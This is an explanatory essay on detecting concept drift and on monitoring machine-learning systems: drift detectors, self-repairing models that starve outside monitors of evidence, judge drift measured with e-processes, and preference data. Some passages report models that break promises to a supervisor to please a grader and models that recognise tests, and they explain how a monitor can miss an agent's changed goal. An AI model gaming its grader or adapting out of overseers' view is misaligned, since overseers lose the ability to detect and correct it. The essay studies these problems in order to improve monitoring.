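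To measure detection directly, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, inserted drifts into seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any drift it already had, then introduced one change at a random point. They used four kinds of change:

- dropping many examples of one class
- relabelling one class as another
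- reordering the input features
- dropping examples with high values of one feature

The experiments included 50 trials for each dataset and kind of change, and an alarm counted as correct only if it came within a set time.

SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with older ones, were the most consistent of the 14 detectors. Page-Hinkley was among the worst, even after tuning. Most detectors did worse when the change was gradual. The results also confirmed the weakness of input-only methods. One of these, ABCD(X), ranked first on every dataset when the features were abruptly reordered, but its average rank was 13.1 when one class abruptly took another's label.

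This benchmark's shuffling removes the persistence that made the last label a good guess on the Electricity stream, so the results may not carry over to streams where neighbouring examples resemble each other. The benchmark also assumes that every label arrives immediately, as Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge.

A detector's performance also depends on the model it monitors. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) treat the model as a measuring instrument, since a detector has access only to the model's errors, not the drift itself. On one synthetic stream with gradual drift, they compared DDM, ADWIN and CUSUM using a score that combined delays, false alarms and missed drifts. DDM scored highest when it monitored Naive Bayes and lowest when it monitored a Hoeffding tree.

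They then built a simple standard classifier and tested ten detectors on 16 datasets by having them monitor it. They counted a second alarm for the same drift as a repeat instead of a false alarm. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN caught the most drifts but was prone to false alarms, while DDM and Page-Hinkley gave fewer false alarms but reacted slowly. Page-Hinkley's overall score was competitive, although it did poorly in the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues. A designer choosing a detector would therefore first have to decide how many false alarms to accept in exchange for a faster response.

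### A CoinRun that drifts

A hypothetical example shows how long a detector might take to detect drift in CoinRun, where the agent learned to run to the right instead of to the coin. The calculation ignores random fluctuation and assumes that the agent has stopped learning, because a model that keeps adapting can hide drift.

Suppose the coins are initially at the right-hand end and the agent misses 1% of them. Each missed coin counts as an error, and CUSUM monitors the errors with p_0 = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and λ = 25.

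In the first case, an update to the game moves many coins at once, and the miss rate jumps by 0.59, to 0.60. The sum grows by 0.58 per episode, so it reaches 25 after about 43 episodes (25/0.58). By then the agent has missed about 25 more coins than usual.

In the second case, the coins move gradually and the miss rate rises by 0.00001 per episode. For the first 1,000 episodes, the increase is within the tolerance, so the sum stays at zero. After u more episodes, the sum is 0.00001 × u²/2, which reaches 25 when u is about 2,236. The alarm therefore comes after about 3,240 episodes, when the miss rate is about 4%. By then there have been 0.00001 × 3,240²/2, or about 52, extra misses.

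The gradual change takes 75 times as long to detect but costs only about twice as many coins, because CUSUM signals a change after 25 mistakes beyond the tolerance, however long they take to accumulate.

These figures assume that someone records in every episode whether the agent got the coin. If a person instead checks one episode in 100, CUSUM still needs about 43 checked episodes to detect the sudden jump, but the agent plays about 4,300 episodes in that time.

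| Change in the miss rate | Episodes checked | Delay in episodes | Extra coins missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 0.59 | All | 43 | 25 |
| Jump of 0.59 | 1 in 100 | 4,300 | 2,500 |
| Rise of 0.00001 per episode | All | 3,240 | 52 |
| Rise of 0.00001 per episode | 1 in 100 | 23,400 | 2,700 |

With so few checks, sudden and gradual changes lead to nearly the same number of excess misses. In both cases the person has to find at least 25 of them, and about 100 occur for each one found. The frequency of checks matters far more here than the speed of the game's changes.

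Lowering the threshold to λ = 8 would shorten the delay between the jump and the alarm to about 14 checked episodes, or 1,400 in all. But nine misses in a row would then set off the alarm, and false alarms would be much more common.

### Who supplies the true error

These detectors are hard to use on a system's goal mainly because they need the true error. In the electricity market, the next price shows whether a prediction was right, so labels arrive without extra work. After deployment, people seldom score an agent on its intended goal. CoinRun's reward for touching the coin would be enough if it kept running after training, but many real tasks have no such automatic check, and a person has to judge the result. Scheduled retraining, which did so well on the eleven streams, also needs fresh, correct labels.

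A detector that monitors the reward from a convenient proxy can't reveal that the proxy has stopped matching the intended goal. Suppose the detector counts an error whenever the agent fails to reach the right-hand end of the level. The agent gets there almost every time, so the detector's sum stays near zero even if the agent misses most of the coins. Counting missed coins would fail in the same way if the designers changed the goal to collecting gems.

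Methods that work without labels detect only some kinds of drift. STUDD trains a second model to imitate the first and monitors how often the imitation fails. Unfamiliar inputs can raise that failure rate, but it stays the same when only the correct answers change. In tests by Cerqueira and colleagues, STUDD did well when high values of one feature gradually disappeared, and worse when examples of one class were relabeled as another.

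An input-only detector could react to moved coins, because the coin's position is part of the picture, but it could react just as strongly to new background scenery that the agent handles well. A designer could still use such alarms to choose which episodes a person should score, although in the mentor experiment unusual scenes were only about as good a cue as random timing. For the running newsletter, only new answers from the reader could set off an alarm.

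## An alarm on a model that keeps repairing itself

The drifting CoinRun calculation assumed that the agent had stopped learning. Many models for data streams keep learning, which can remove the errors that a drift detector counts. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato and colleagues measured this effect by pairing a model that updates itself with an outside monitor meant to alert human operators. The model often recovered before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

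### Two ways the forest adapts

The model was an Adaptive Random Forest, the most consistent strategy on the eleven real streams. Here it had ten trees, and it adapts in two ways:

- Leaf updates. Each leaf of a tree keeps counts of the right answers for the examples that have reached it. New labels change those counts, so a leaf's prediction can flip while the rest of the tree stays the same.
- Tree replacement. Each tree has its own ADWIN detector. After a warning, the forest starts training a new tree in the background, and if the detector then confirms a drift, the new tree replaces the old one.

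The forest reacts quickly because any of its ten detectors can trigger the first replacement. After a large change, it made its first replacement about eight times sooner on average than a single adaptive tree did.

The outside monitor was a CUSUM detector, which raises an alarm when its sum of excess mistakes reaches a threshold λ. It received the forest's errors on artificial streams with two numerical features. At first, the right answer depended on whether the two features added up to more than 0. Then this boundary abruptly rose. This was real drift, since examples between the old and new boundaries now had a different right answer. The further the boundary moved, the more the error rate jumped, up to a maximum of 0.50.

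### The race between recovery and alarm

Suppose the error rate jumps by Δ = 0.33 and the monitor has a tolerance of δ = 0.01. The sum then grows by 0.32 per example on average, so it needs about 156 examples to reach a threshold of 50. But the forest also learns from each of those examples. Once its error rate is back to normal, the sum starts to shrink.

To analyse this race, Minato and colleagues treat the extra errors as a burst, or transient, in which the error rate stays Δ above normal for W examples and then returns to normal. Let s be the monitor's sum when the change happens, and let μ = Δ − δ. If λ is greater than s + μW, then

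P(the sum reaches λ during the transient) ≤ W × exp(−(2/W) × (λ − s − μW)²)

The product μW is the expected amount of evidence the monitor collects before the forest recovers. The bracketed term is the gap between the threshold and that amount, which only an unlucky run of mistakes could close. The chance of an alarm falls very quickly as the gap widens. Minato and colleagues call the result starvation.

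For example, suppose the threshold is 50, the jump is 0.33 and the sum starts at zero. If the forest recovers in 100 examples, the expected sum is 32 and the chance of an alarm is at most 15%. If it recovers in 50 examples, the expected sum is 16 and the chance is practically zero. The bound applies only until the forest recovers. Random fluctuation will eventually push the sum over any threshold, but an alarm long after the recovery is not evidence of the change.

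Looking back at the forest's errors can also be misleading. One of the largest changes raised the error rate by about 0.50, but a standard sliding-window average showed a rise of about 0.02 because most of the window came from after the recovery.

### Which adaptation hides the change

Minato and colleagues replayed each stream from the moment of the change with parts of the forest's adaptation switched off. They compared these replays with one of a completely frozen forest to work out how much of the extra error each part removed. The table also gives the number of drifts the monitor detected at a threshold of 50 and a jump of 0.33.

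| Adaptation allowed after the change | Share of the erased error due to the added part | Drifts detected out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf updates only | 98.6% | 49 |
| Leaf updates and the first tree replacement | 0.71% | 18 |
| Everything | 0.56% | 0 |

Leaf updates did nearly all the repair, yet the first tree replacement reduced the monitor's detections by 31, probably because the percentages are shares of a large total. If a frozen forest would have made 1,000 extra mistakes, 0.71% of them would be about seven. With only leaf updates, the sum reached the threshold of 50 in about half the runs, so in many runs it must have ended up close to 50, and seven fewer mistakes could have kept it below the threshold.

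### Why larger changes can be harder to detect

A larger change produces mistakes faster, but it also makes the forest recover sooner. The monitor's peak sum averaged about 5 for very small jumps in the error rate, about 33 for jumps of 0.19 to 0.25, and only about 19 for a jump of 0.50.

With a threshold of 50, the monitor therefore detected fewer than 1% of changes of any size. With a threshold of 25, it missed every change with a jump below 0.11, only 8% of those near 0.33, and 96% of those at 0.50. Most of the alarms near 0.33 came after the forest had replaced its first tree. Older research was unlikely to find this pattern because the jumps in SEA, a classic artificial benchmark for drift, are no larger than 0.21.

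The effect also appeared in simulated financial data. The Page-Hinkley test detected 932 of 1,080 drifts when it monitored a single tree with no internal detector, and none when it monitored the adaptive forest. It detected some drifts in the forest when the forest's internal detectors checked for drift every 32 examples instead of after each one.

### Lower thresholds and windowed detectors

With a threshold of 8, the monitor reliably detected jumps above 0.15, but only on clean data. On noisy data, the forest makes mistakes even when nothing has changed, and chance clusters of these mistakes can trigger alarms if the threshold is low. The forest also sometimes replaces a tree unnecessarily. The new tree has seen few examples, so it can cause a burst of mistakes that looks like drift from outside the forest. On a real stream of insect measurements with one true change, Page-Hinkley raised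 86 alarms on the adaptive forest and 7 on a single tree.

Minato and colleagues looked for a threshold that would catch 95% of changes while keeping false alarms within a limit. On the clean artificial streams, a threshold of about 22 worked for jumps between 0.20 and 0.40. No threshold worked for jumps below 0.12, and results for jumps of 0.50 were too unstable to support one.

Windowed detectors such as ADWIN compare recent errors with older ones instead of adding them up, so a short burst of errors can trigger them. ADWIN detected 1,063 of the 1,080 financial drifts while monitoring the adaptive forest. But it has to check often. When ADWIN checked every 32 examples and the forest's own detectors checked after each one, ADWIN missed more than half of the changes with jumps above 0.35.

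KSWIN, another windowed detector, found every drift in the financial data, where the error rate before each change was zero. On streams with some errors from the start, it detected 71% of drifts, compared with 93% for CUSUM, and raised eight or nine false alarms per 1,000 examples before the change. Windowed detectors can also miss a burst that is short compared with their window.

### From a steady score to a steady goal

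The forest really did recover, because it learned the new right answers. The only problem was that its operators got no alert that something had changed. The consequences could be worse for a system with a misgeneralized goal. The following argument is an inference from the forest results, and nobody appears to have tested it directly.

Suppose a CoinRun agent has learned to run to the right-hand wall and keeps learning after release. An update moves every coin to the foot of a flagpole in the middle of the level. The agent misses coins for a while, then learns to run to the flagpole, and its score returns to 99%. Its learned goal has changed from one proxy to another, although the designers wanted the coin all along. If the agent relearned quickly enough, a monitor that tracks its score might never raise an alarm. When a system keeps adapting to its specified objective, a steady score does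 not show that its learned goal has stayed the same.

The evidence for the forest comes from classifiers of tabular data that received every label immediately, and most of the changes tested were abrupt. Minato and colleagues tested no agents and left neural networks to future work. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) studies a partly similar case, image classifiers that adapt without labels. One adaptation method, TENT, adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident. As the researchers added noise to the images, TENT kept the error rate within its limit for longer. But TENT also tends to lower the network's uncertainty over time, so an alarm based on uncertainty could miss rising errors. The researchers corrected for this by resetting the alarm's threshold after each update, using 1,000 labelled examples from before the shift. The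 alarm then worked even when they made a network collapse into giving every image the same label.

Two studies of language models show more directly that behaviour can change in ways the reward does not reveal. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on the correct answer. When at least half of the training hints were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The researchers describe the change in a trait's average level T after one update as

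ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait and ω is the factor by which the update changes that answer's probability. If answers that follow hints tend to earn reward, updates make them more likely and hint-following spreads, even though the reward never mentions hints.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run without safety training. They asked whether the model pursued its developers' wishes or the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The two goals produce identical behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers trained copies of each version on two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty.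 The other set reversed these preferences.

The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The models had become more sensitive to what the grader rewarded during training, and ordinary scores could not have shown this while the grader rewarded what the developers wanted. Neither study followed a deployed system with a steady score, so they support only part of the inference.

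### Keeping a frozen copy

One remedy is to monitor a model that does not repair itself. Minato and colleagues tried a forest with no internal detectors, and Page-Hinkley missed none of the changes with jumps of 0.25 or more. But after the largest change, this forest was right only about 74.5% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the adaptive one. (A completely frozen forest would have been right about half the time, so this one was probably still learning through its leaves, only more slowly.)

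A designer could avoid that loss by letting the adaptive model make the decisions and running a frozen copy beside it just for the monitor. For a classifier, this takes little more than extra computing time, since both models can use the same labels. It is harder for an agent. The frozen copy has to act before anyone can count its mistakes, so it would need a simulator or a share of the real tasks.

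An alarm from the frozen copy would show that conditions had changed, but not what the live system had learned in response. To find that out, designers can give both models the same fixed set of cases and compare their choices. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) compares each updated model with the original in this way, using a reference set kept out of training.

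Comparing with the original matters because small changes can add up over many updates. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing deployed language models, instead measures the share of requests that two successive versions handle differently, such as when the newer version answers a request that the older one declined. Suppose each of 40 updates changes the outcome for a different 1% of requests. The measure would be 1% every time, although the last version would differ from the original on 40% of requests. The measure also misses changes in what an answer says, as *RADE* acknowledges.

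A frozen copy also goes out of date when the intended goal changes. If last year's spam filter delivers the running newsletter and this year's filter blocks it, the disagreement alone does not show which filter is right.

### Logging the updates

Designers can also log the model's repairs. The software that Minato and colleagues used already counts tree replacements, and after moderate or large changes, the timing of the first replacement was a fairly good guide to when the extra error had halved. But replacements accounted for only a small part of the repair, and the forest replaced some trees even when nothing had changed. A useful log would also have to include the leaf updates.

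*Learning Parameter Distributions to Detect Concept Drift in Data Streams* (Haug and Kasneci, 2020) presents ERICS, a method that monitors changes in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. ERICS raises an alarm when these changes increase by more than a threshold over a recent period. It gives false alarms early in training, when the parameters are changing anyway, and it can miss a drift that leaves them unchanged.

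Zhang, Bui and Apley (2020), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, keep the model fixed and monitor the direction in which each new example would push its parameters. These pushes average to zero while the model fits the data, but generally not after real drift, even if the error rate stays the same. For example, a user might tire of the newsletter just as they start to welcome shop offers that the filter had been delivering by mistake. The filter then makes as many mistakes as before, but the new mistakes push its parameters in a different direction.

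Zhang and colleagues suggest switching adaptation on only after the monitor has detected a change. Minato and colleagues propose something similar for the forest but have not tested it. The forest would have to hold back its leaf updates as well as its tree replacements. With a threshold of 25 and a jump of 0.33, it would go through about 78 examples and make about 26 extra mistakes before it could start to learn.

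A log could at least show when to check an agent's goals. In the flagpole example, it would record a burst of learning just after the coins moved, but it would not show whether the agent was now pursuing the coin or the flagpole.

### A measure outside training

The designers could distinguish those two goals by keeping a set of levels with coins in random places and never training on them. An agent that runs to the flagpole would do badly on these levels, even if it scored well on ordinary levels. Soubki and colleagues' questions with wrong hints serve the same purpose for a language model.

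Such a measure needs more than a single overall score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests tendencies such as accepting correction and refusing dangerous requests. In one case, the change affected only some dimensions of behaviour, and an overall score would have missed it. To find out how much change the instrument can detect, its developers also try it on models they have altered by known amounts.

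The designers also have to think of the right cases in advance, and a capable model may recognise them as tests. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. Their method makes this less likely by changing what the model believes before the test, but it requires access to the model's weights and extra training for every version they examine. Any such measure also loses its independence if developers train on it or use it to choose which updates to keep, because it becomes part of the specified objective and the system can adapt to it too.

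## When the judge that measures behaviour changes

A measure kept outside training still needs something to score the system's behaviour. For a language model, this is often a second language model, the judge, which scores each reply. The judge usually runs on another company's servers, and that company may update it without notice. If the average score then falls, the system may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter.

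*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations by having the judge repeatedly re-mark a fixed set of items that people have already marked. Unlike ordinary statistical tests, the test used for this method must stay valid however often someone checks the result.

### Why repeated checks produce false alarms

Suppose a team compares recent marks with a baseline and raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. If the team fixes the sample size in advance and tests once, an unchanged system sets off the alarm 5% of the time.

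Each time a monitor checks newly arrived marks, random variation has another chance to trigger a false alarm. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Repeated checks on a growing dataset share data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), data with no real effect was checked 100 times per run, and 37.6% of runs produced a false alarm. With unlimited data, the chance of a false alarm can reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

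Standard drift detectors do not solve this. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that ADWIN limits false alarms within one window, but the number of windows grows with the stream.

### Betting that something has changed

An e-process measures evidence as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 unit and, before each mark arrives, bets that the judge has changed. The odds are fair if nothing has changed, so expected wealth stays at 1. If the judge has changed, a sensible gambler tends to get richer. Each bet multiplies the wealth by an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, which here is that nothing has changed.

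For example, suppose an unchanged judge is equally likely to score an old item above or below its usual level. The gambler always bets half of their current wealth on "below". A correct guess multiplies their wealth by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5, which averages to 1, so the bet is fair.

| Check | Judge's mark | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below | 1.50 |
| 2 | Below | 2.25 |
| 3 | Above | 1.13 |
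| 4 | Below | 1.69 |
| 5 | Below | 2.53 |
| 6 | Below | 3.80 |
| 7 | Below | 5.70 |
| 8 | Below | 8.54 |
| 9 | Below | 12.81 |
| 10 | Below | 19.22 |
| 11 | Below | 28.83 |

For a false-alarm chance of 5%, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 1/0.05, or 20, which happens at check 11.

A wealth of 20 is enough because, if nothing has changed, at most 5% of gamblers playing this game would ever reach it, however long they played. No stopping rule makes a fair game profitable, so if each gambler stopped on reaching 20, their average wealth could not rise above 1. Nobody's wealth can be negative, so if more than one gambler in 20 reached 20, those winners alone would bring the average above 1. The general result, Ville's inequality, is that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The team can check the wealth after every mark and stop whenever it likes, as long as the gambler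 sets each stake before seeing the result.

This protection slows detection. In the simulation with 100 looks, e-processes gave false positives in about 2% of runs, well under the 5% allowed. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains that the threshold is stricter than a finite run needs because it has to cover an endless one.

A gambler who starts on the first day may also lose money long before anything changes. Farran handles this by dividing the initial unit among bets, one for each possible starting step, and giving 1/(τ(τ + 1)) to the bet that starts at step τ. These shares add up to 1, so the guarantee still holds. But a bet that starts at step 1,000 has to grow about 20 million-fold to set off the alarm by itself. If each win multiplies the bet by 1.5, that takes 42 wins in a row instead of eight.

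### Anchor items

Li calls the fixed items anchors. People mark them before monitoring starts, and their marks never change. At regular intervals, the current judge re-marks one anchor chosen at random. If marks run from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap between judge and human is

g = (judge's mark − human mark + 1)/2

so 0.5 means that they agree. Let q_0 be the original judge's average gap over all the anchors. The e-value for a bet that the judge has become harsher is

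e = 1 + λ(q_0 − g)

where λ is the stake, based only on earlier results. A second process reverses the sign and bets that the judge has become more lenient. The worked example is the special case in which g is always 0 or 1, q_0 is 0.5 and λ is 1.

One of Li's datasets has five marks per reply, for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Each mark needs two processes, one for each direction, so ten processes share a false-alarm allowance of 10%. Each gets 1%, so its threshold is 100. If a new judge lowers one of the marks by 0.15, g falls by 0.075, and with λ at 1 the wealth grows by about 7.5% per anchor. Ignoring noise, the wealth reaches 100 after 64 anchors. If the judge re-marks one anchor for every five ordinary items, it will have marked 320 ordinary items by then.

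A change in the product cannot move the anchors, because the product did not write them during monitoring. A change in the judge, however, affects both the anchors and the marks for the product. Li's main monitor, a separate set of e-processes that looks for falls in the product's marks, may therefore raise an alarm when only the judge has changed. A waiting period of W items, the guard window, helps to settle the cause:

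- The verdict is "judge" if the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm or within W items after it.
- The verdict is "system" if the main alarm goes off and no anchor alarm follows within W items.
- The verdict is "none" if neither alarm goes off.

When the product and the judge have both changed, the intended verdict is still "judge", because nobody can trust the main monitor until the judge has a new baseline.

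### Two real changes of judge

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies with human ratings, and on TL;DR, a set of summaries. Each condition had 60 runs of 1,200 items, and any change came after item 300. The judge re-marked one of 200 anchors for every five items.

The original judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test, Li replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most marks by 0.02 to 0.07. In another, Li kept the original model but gave it a stricter prompt, which lowered most marks by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR.

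Two other methods received the same anchor marks. One was a z-test at the 5% level, repeated on a rolling window, which Li describes as standard industry practice. The other was the Page-Hinkley test, with its threshold calibrated on 60 streams without drift.

| Method | Dataset | False alarms without drift | Lenient judge detected | Strict judge detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | HelpSteer2 | 3% | 97% | 97% |
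| E-process | TL;DR | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Rolling z-test | HelpSteer2 | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Rolling z-test | TL;DR | 67% | 83% | 83% |
| Page-Hinkley | HelpSteer2 | 8% | 8% | 65% |
| Page-Hinkley | TL;DR | 3% | 40% | 100% |

The z-test's detection rates mean little because it raised so many false alarms. In 16 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs, it raised one before the judge had changed. Page-Hinkley rarely raised false alarms, but on HelpSteer2 it detected the lenient judge no more often than it raised a false alarm. The e-process was reliable but slow. On HelpSteer2, it typically took 498 items to detect the lenient judge and 370 to detect the strict one.

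Finding the right cause was harder than detecting a change. Li ran the strict judge 120 times on each dataset, and in half of those runs the product's quality also fell. With a guard window of 50 items, the method attributed the change to the product in 29 HelpSteer2 runs and 5 TL;DR runs. With a window of 300, those numbers fell to 10 and 0. A longer window delays any attribution to the product, but the chance of wrongly attributing a change to the judge stays within the 10% allowance.

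The method also needs enough anchors. With only 50 anchors, re-marked once every 20 items, the main alarm usually went off long before the anchor alarm. After an artificial change that made the judge much harsher, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. The recommended set-up costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge mark every item, partly because a cheaper model does the routine marking.

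The lenient judge never caused the method to attribute a problem to the product, partly because the main monitor detects only falls in marks. However, a lenient judge's higher marks can hide a real decline, and the anchor alarm might then be the only warning.

### Changes that an average can miss

Li's anchor process tracks the judge's average gap from the human marks, and a judge can change in ways that barely affect an average. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared older and newer judges from three model families on proposals for machine-learning research:

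- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Recalibration can correct most of a shift in the average like this one, though not the marks of individual proposals.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No formula applied to the old marks can recover the new order, so developers have to re-mark the proposals or keep the old judge.
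- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same mark, although it still wrote specific comments on each. Developers should not use it for this task at all.

Gemma's average score for ordinary proposals changed by only 0.11 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Its average on a specially constructed set of anchors changed by 0.30. Anchors can therefore exaggerate a change if they don't resemble the items the judge normally marks. With a different mix of weak and strong items, the effects on the two groups could cancel out, and an e-process based on the average might never raise an alarm.

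Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before replacing a judge. It checks first whether the scores have collapsed onto one value, then whether the ranking has changed, and finally whether the average has moved. They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but a larger sample confirmed the audit's diagnosis of a later change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

### Measuring small changes with a fixed judge

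A biased judge can still be useful if it stays the same. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford argues that the judge's biases cancel when it scores a model before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots.

Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would decline extra resources its task does not require, and 30 about accepting human oversight. A separate model paraphrased each question to give six versions, or probes. Another 35 questions were harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A fixed language model classified every answer as aligned or not.

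Before looking for drift, Kaplan ran a null test in which every model answered every probe twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, as expected by chance.

Kaplan then created drift in known amounts by training two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0 to 100%. The table shows how far the rate of aligned answers on self-interest fell, in percentage points, compared with a model trained only on correct advice.

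| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen works through a question in writing before it answers, which hid nearly all the drift until 90% of the training answers were harmful. When 75% were harmful, even about 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the fall in the behavioural score from 21 points to 5. If an operator shortens the reasoning to save money, the score can therefore drop sharply even though neither the model's weights nor the judge has changed. The team has to keep the reasoning setting fixed too, or test with reasoning both on and off.

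The smallest drift that the self-interest questions would detect 80% of the time was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 with it off, and 8 to 11 for Llama. For harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge. But halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

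A judge's biases cancel only if the same judge marks both sets of replies. Kaplan advises keeping every reply so that a better judge can mark it later. If a provider withdraws the old judge, the new one can also mark the saved replies together with the new ones.

### A robot whose reward depends on the lighting

When a judge's scores also serve as the reward, its measurement errors carry over into what the system learns. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *EvoHIL*, using robot arms that learn tasks such as inserting a USB plug and stowing a medicine box. The robot earns a reward when a camera-based success detector is confident for two frames in a row or when a human operator confirms success.

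Developers usually train such a detector once and don't update it. If the lighting changes, the detector may stop recognising success or report it too early, and the robot then learns from the wrong rewards. This is virtual drift for the detector, because a box in its slot counts as a success under any lighting. But it changes the robot's specified objective, even though the intended goal is the same.

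EvoHIL keeps training the detector on the operator's confirmations. It treats confirmed frames as successes and all others as provisional failures, even those the detector has just rewarded. This keeps the detector's mistakes from becoming training examples of success. A new version must score above 92% on held-out frames, and the working detector then moves only a tenth of the way towards it. EvoHIL does not change past rewards when it updates the detector.

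The researchers changed the scene twice during training on two tasks and measured how well each detector agreed with the operator's confirmations, where guessing scores 50%. When the robot was pushing candy, the fixed detector's agreement fell to about 46%, while the updated one finished at about 96%. For the medicine box, the fixed detector fell to about 40% and the updated one finished at about 91%, although it dropped to about 65% after one of the changes.

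Under changed lighting, the robots also succeeded more often with the full system, in 93% of candy trials and 73% of medicine-box trials, compared with 70% and 47% for a version that did not update its detector. Each figure comes from one selected policy, so another training run might give a different gap.

However, a judge can agree with the operator and still be wrong about whether the task succeeded. If the operator confirms late or forgets to confirm, EvoHIL records a success as a failure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot correct this bias, because the held-out frames are labelled the same way.

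### What anchors cannot show

Anchors would not have revealed the robot's problem, because the change was in the images the detector had to judge, not in the detector itself. If the developers had shown the fixed detector saved photographs from the original scene every day, its answers would have stayed the same. A language-model judge could fail in the same way when users start asking about a new subject. To catch this, people have to mark some recent items as well as the old ones.

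Anchors also hold the old standard in place. Suppose a judge marks the spam filter's decisions, and the anchors include human marks from when the user still wanted the running newsletter. There are four possibilities:

| | The judge stays the same | The judge changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The user still wants the newsletter** | No alarm, correctly | Alarm, correctly |
| **The user no longer wants it** | No alarm, although the judge is out of date | Alarm, even if the judge now follows the user's new wishes |

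In the bottom row, the anchors make a judge that has kept up with the user look worse than one that has not. Li acknowledges that a change in the standard weakens the case for blaming the judge and recommends having people re-mark the anchors periodically.

New human marks require a new baseline and a new e-process. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* similarly says that guarantees in general may need rebuilding after a detected change. If each restart allows a fresh 5% chance of a false alarm, ten periods of monitoring could have a combined chance of up to 50%. A team could instead allow 2.5% for the first period, 1.25% for the next, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. The alarm threshold would then double each time, from 40 to 80 to 160, which would slow detection.

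It would also help to keep the old human marks next to the new ones. If a changed judge matches the new marks but not the old, it has probably followed the change in the standard. If it matches neither, the judge is more likely to be faulty.

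## Preference data that goes out of date

Developers use human marks to train language models as well as to check a judge. These marks are usually comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Companies may collect comparisons over months or years, so a training set can contain choices that the same people would no longer make.

### From comparisons to a trained model

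The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a to a prompt x a reward r(x, a), a number for how good people find it. The chance that a person prefers response a to response b is then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

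Nobody can observe the rewards directly, so developers fit a reward model that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly on the reward model while staying close to a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same language model.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, set out the derivation. The policy π that best balances reward against closeness to the reference satisfies

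r(x, a) = τ log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + τ log Z(x)

Here π(a|x) is the probability that the model gives response a, π_ref(a|x) is the same for the reference model, and τ sets how tightly training holds the two together. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. That leaves

h = τ log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − τ log(π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x))

If a is the response the person preferred, DPO minimises the sum of −log σ(h) over all comparisons. This makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way.

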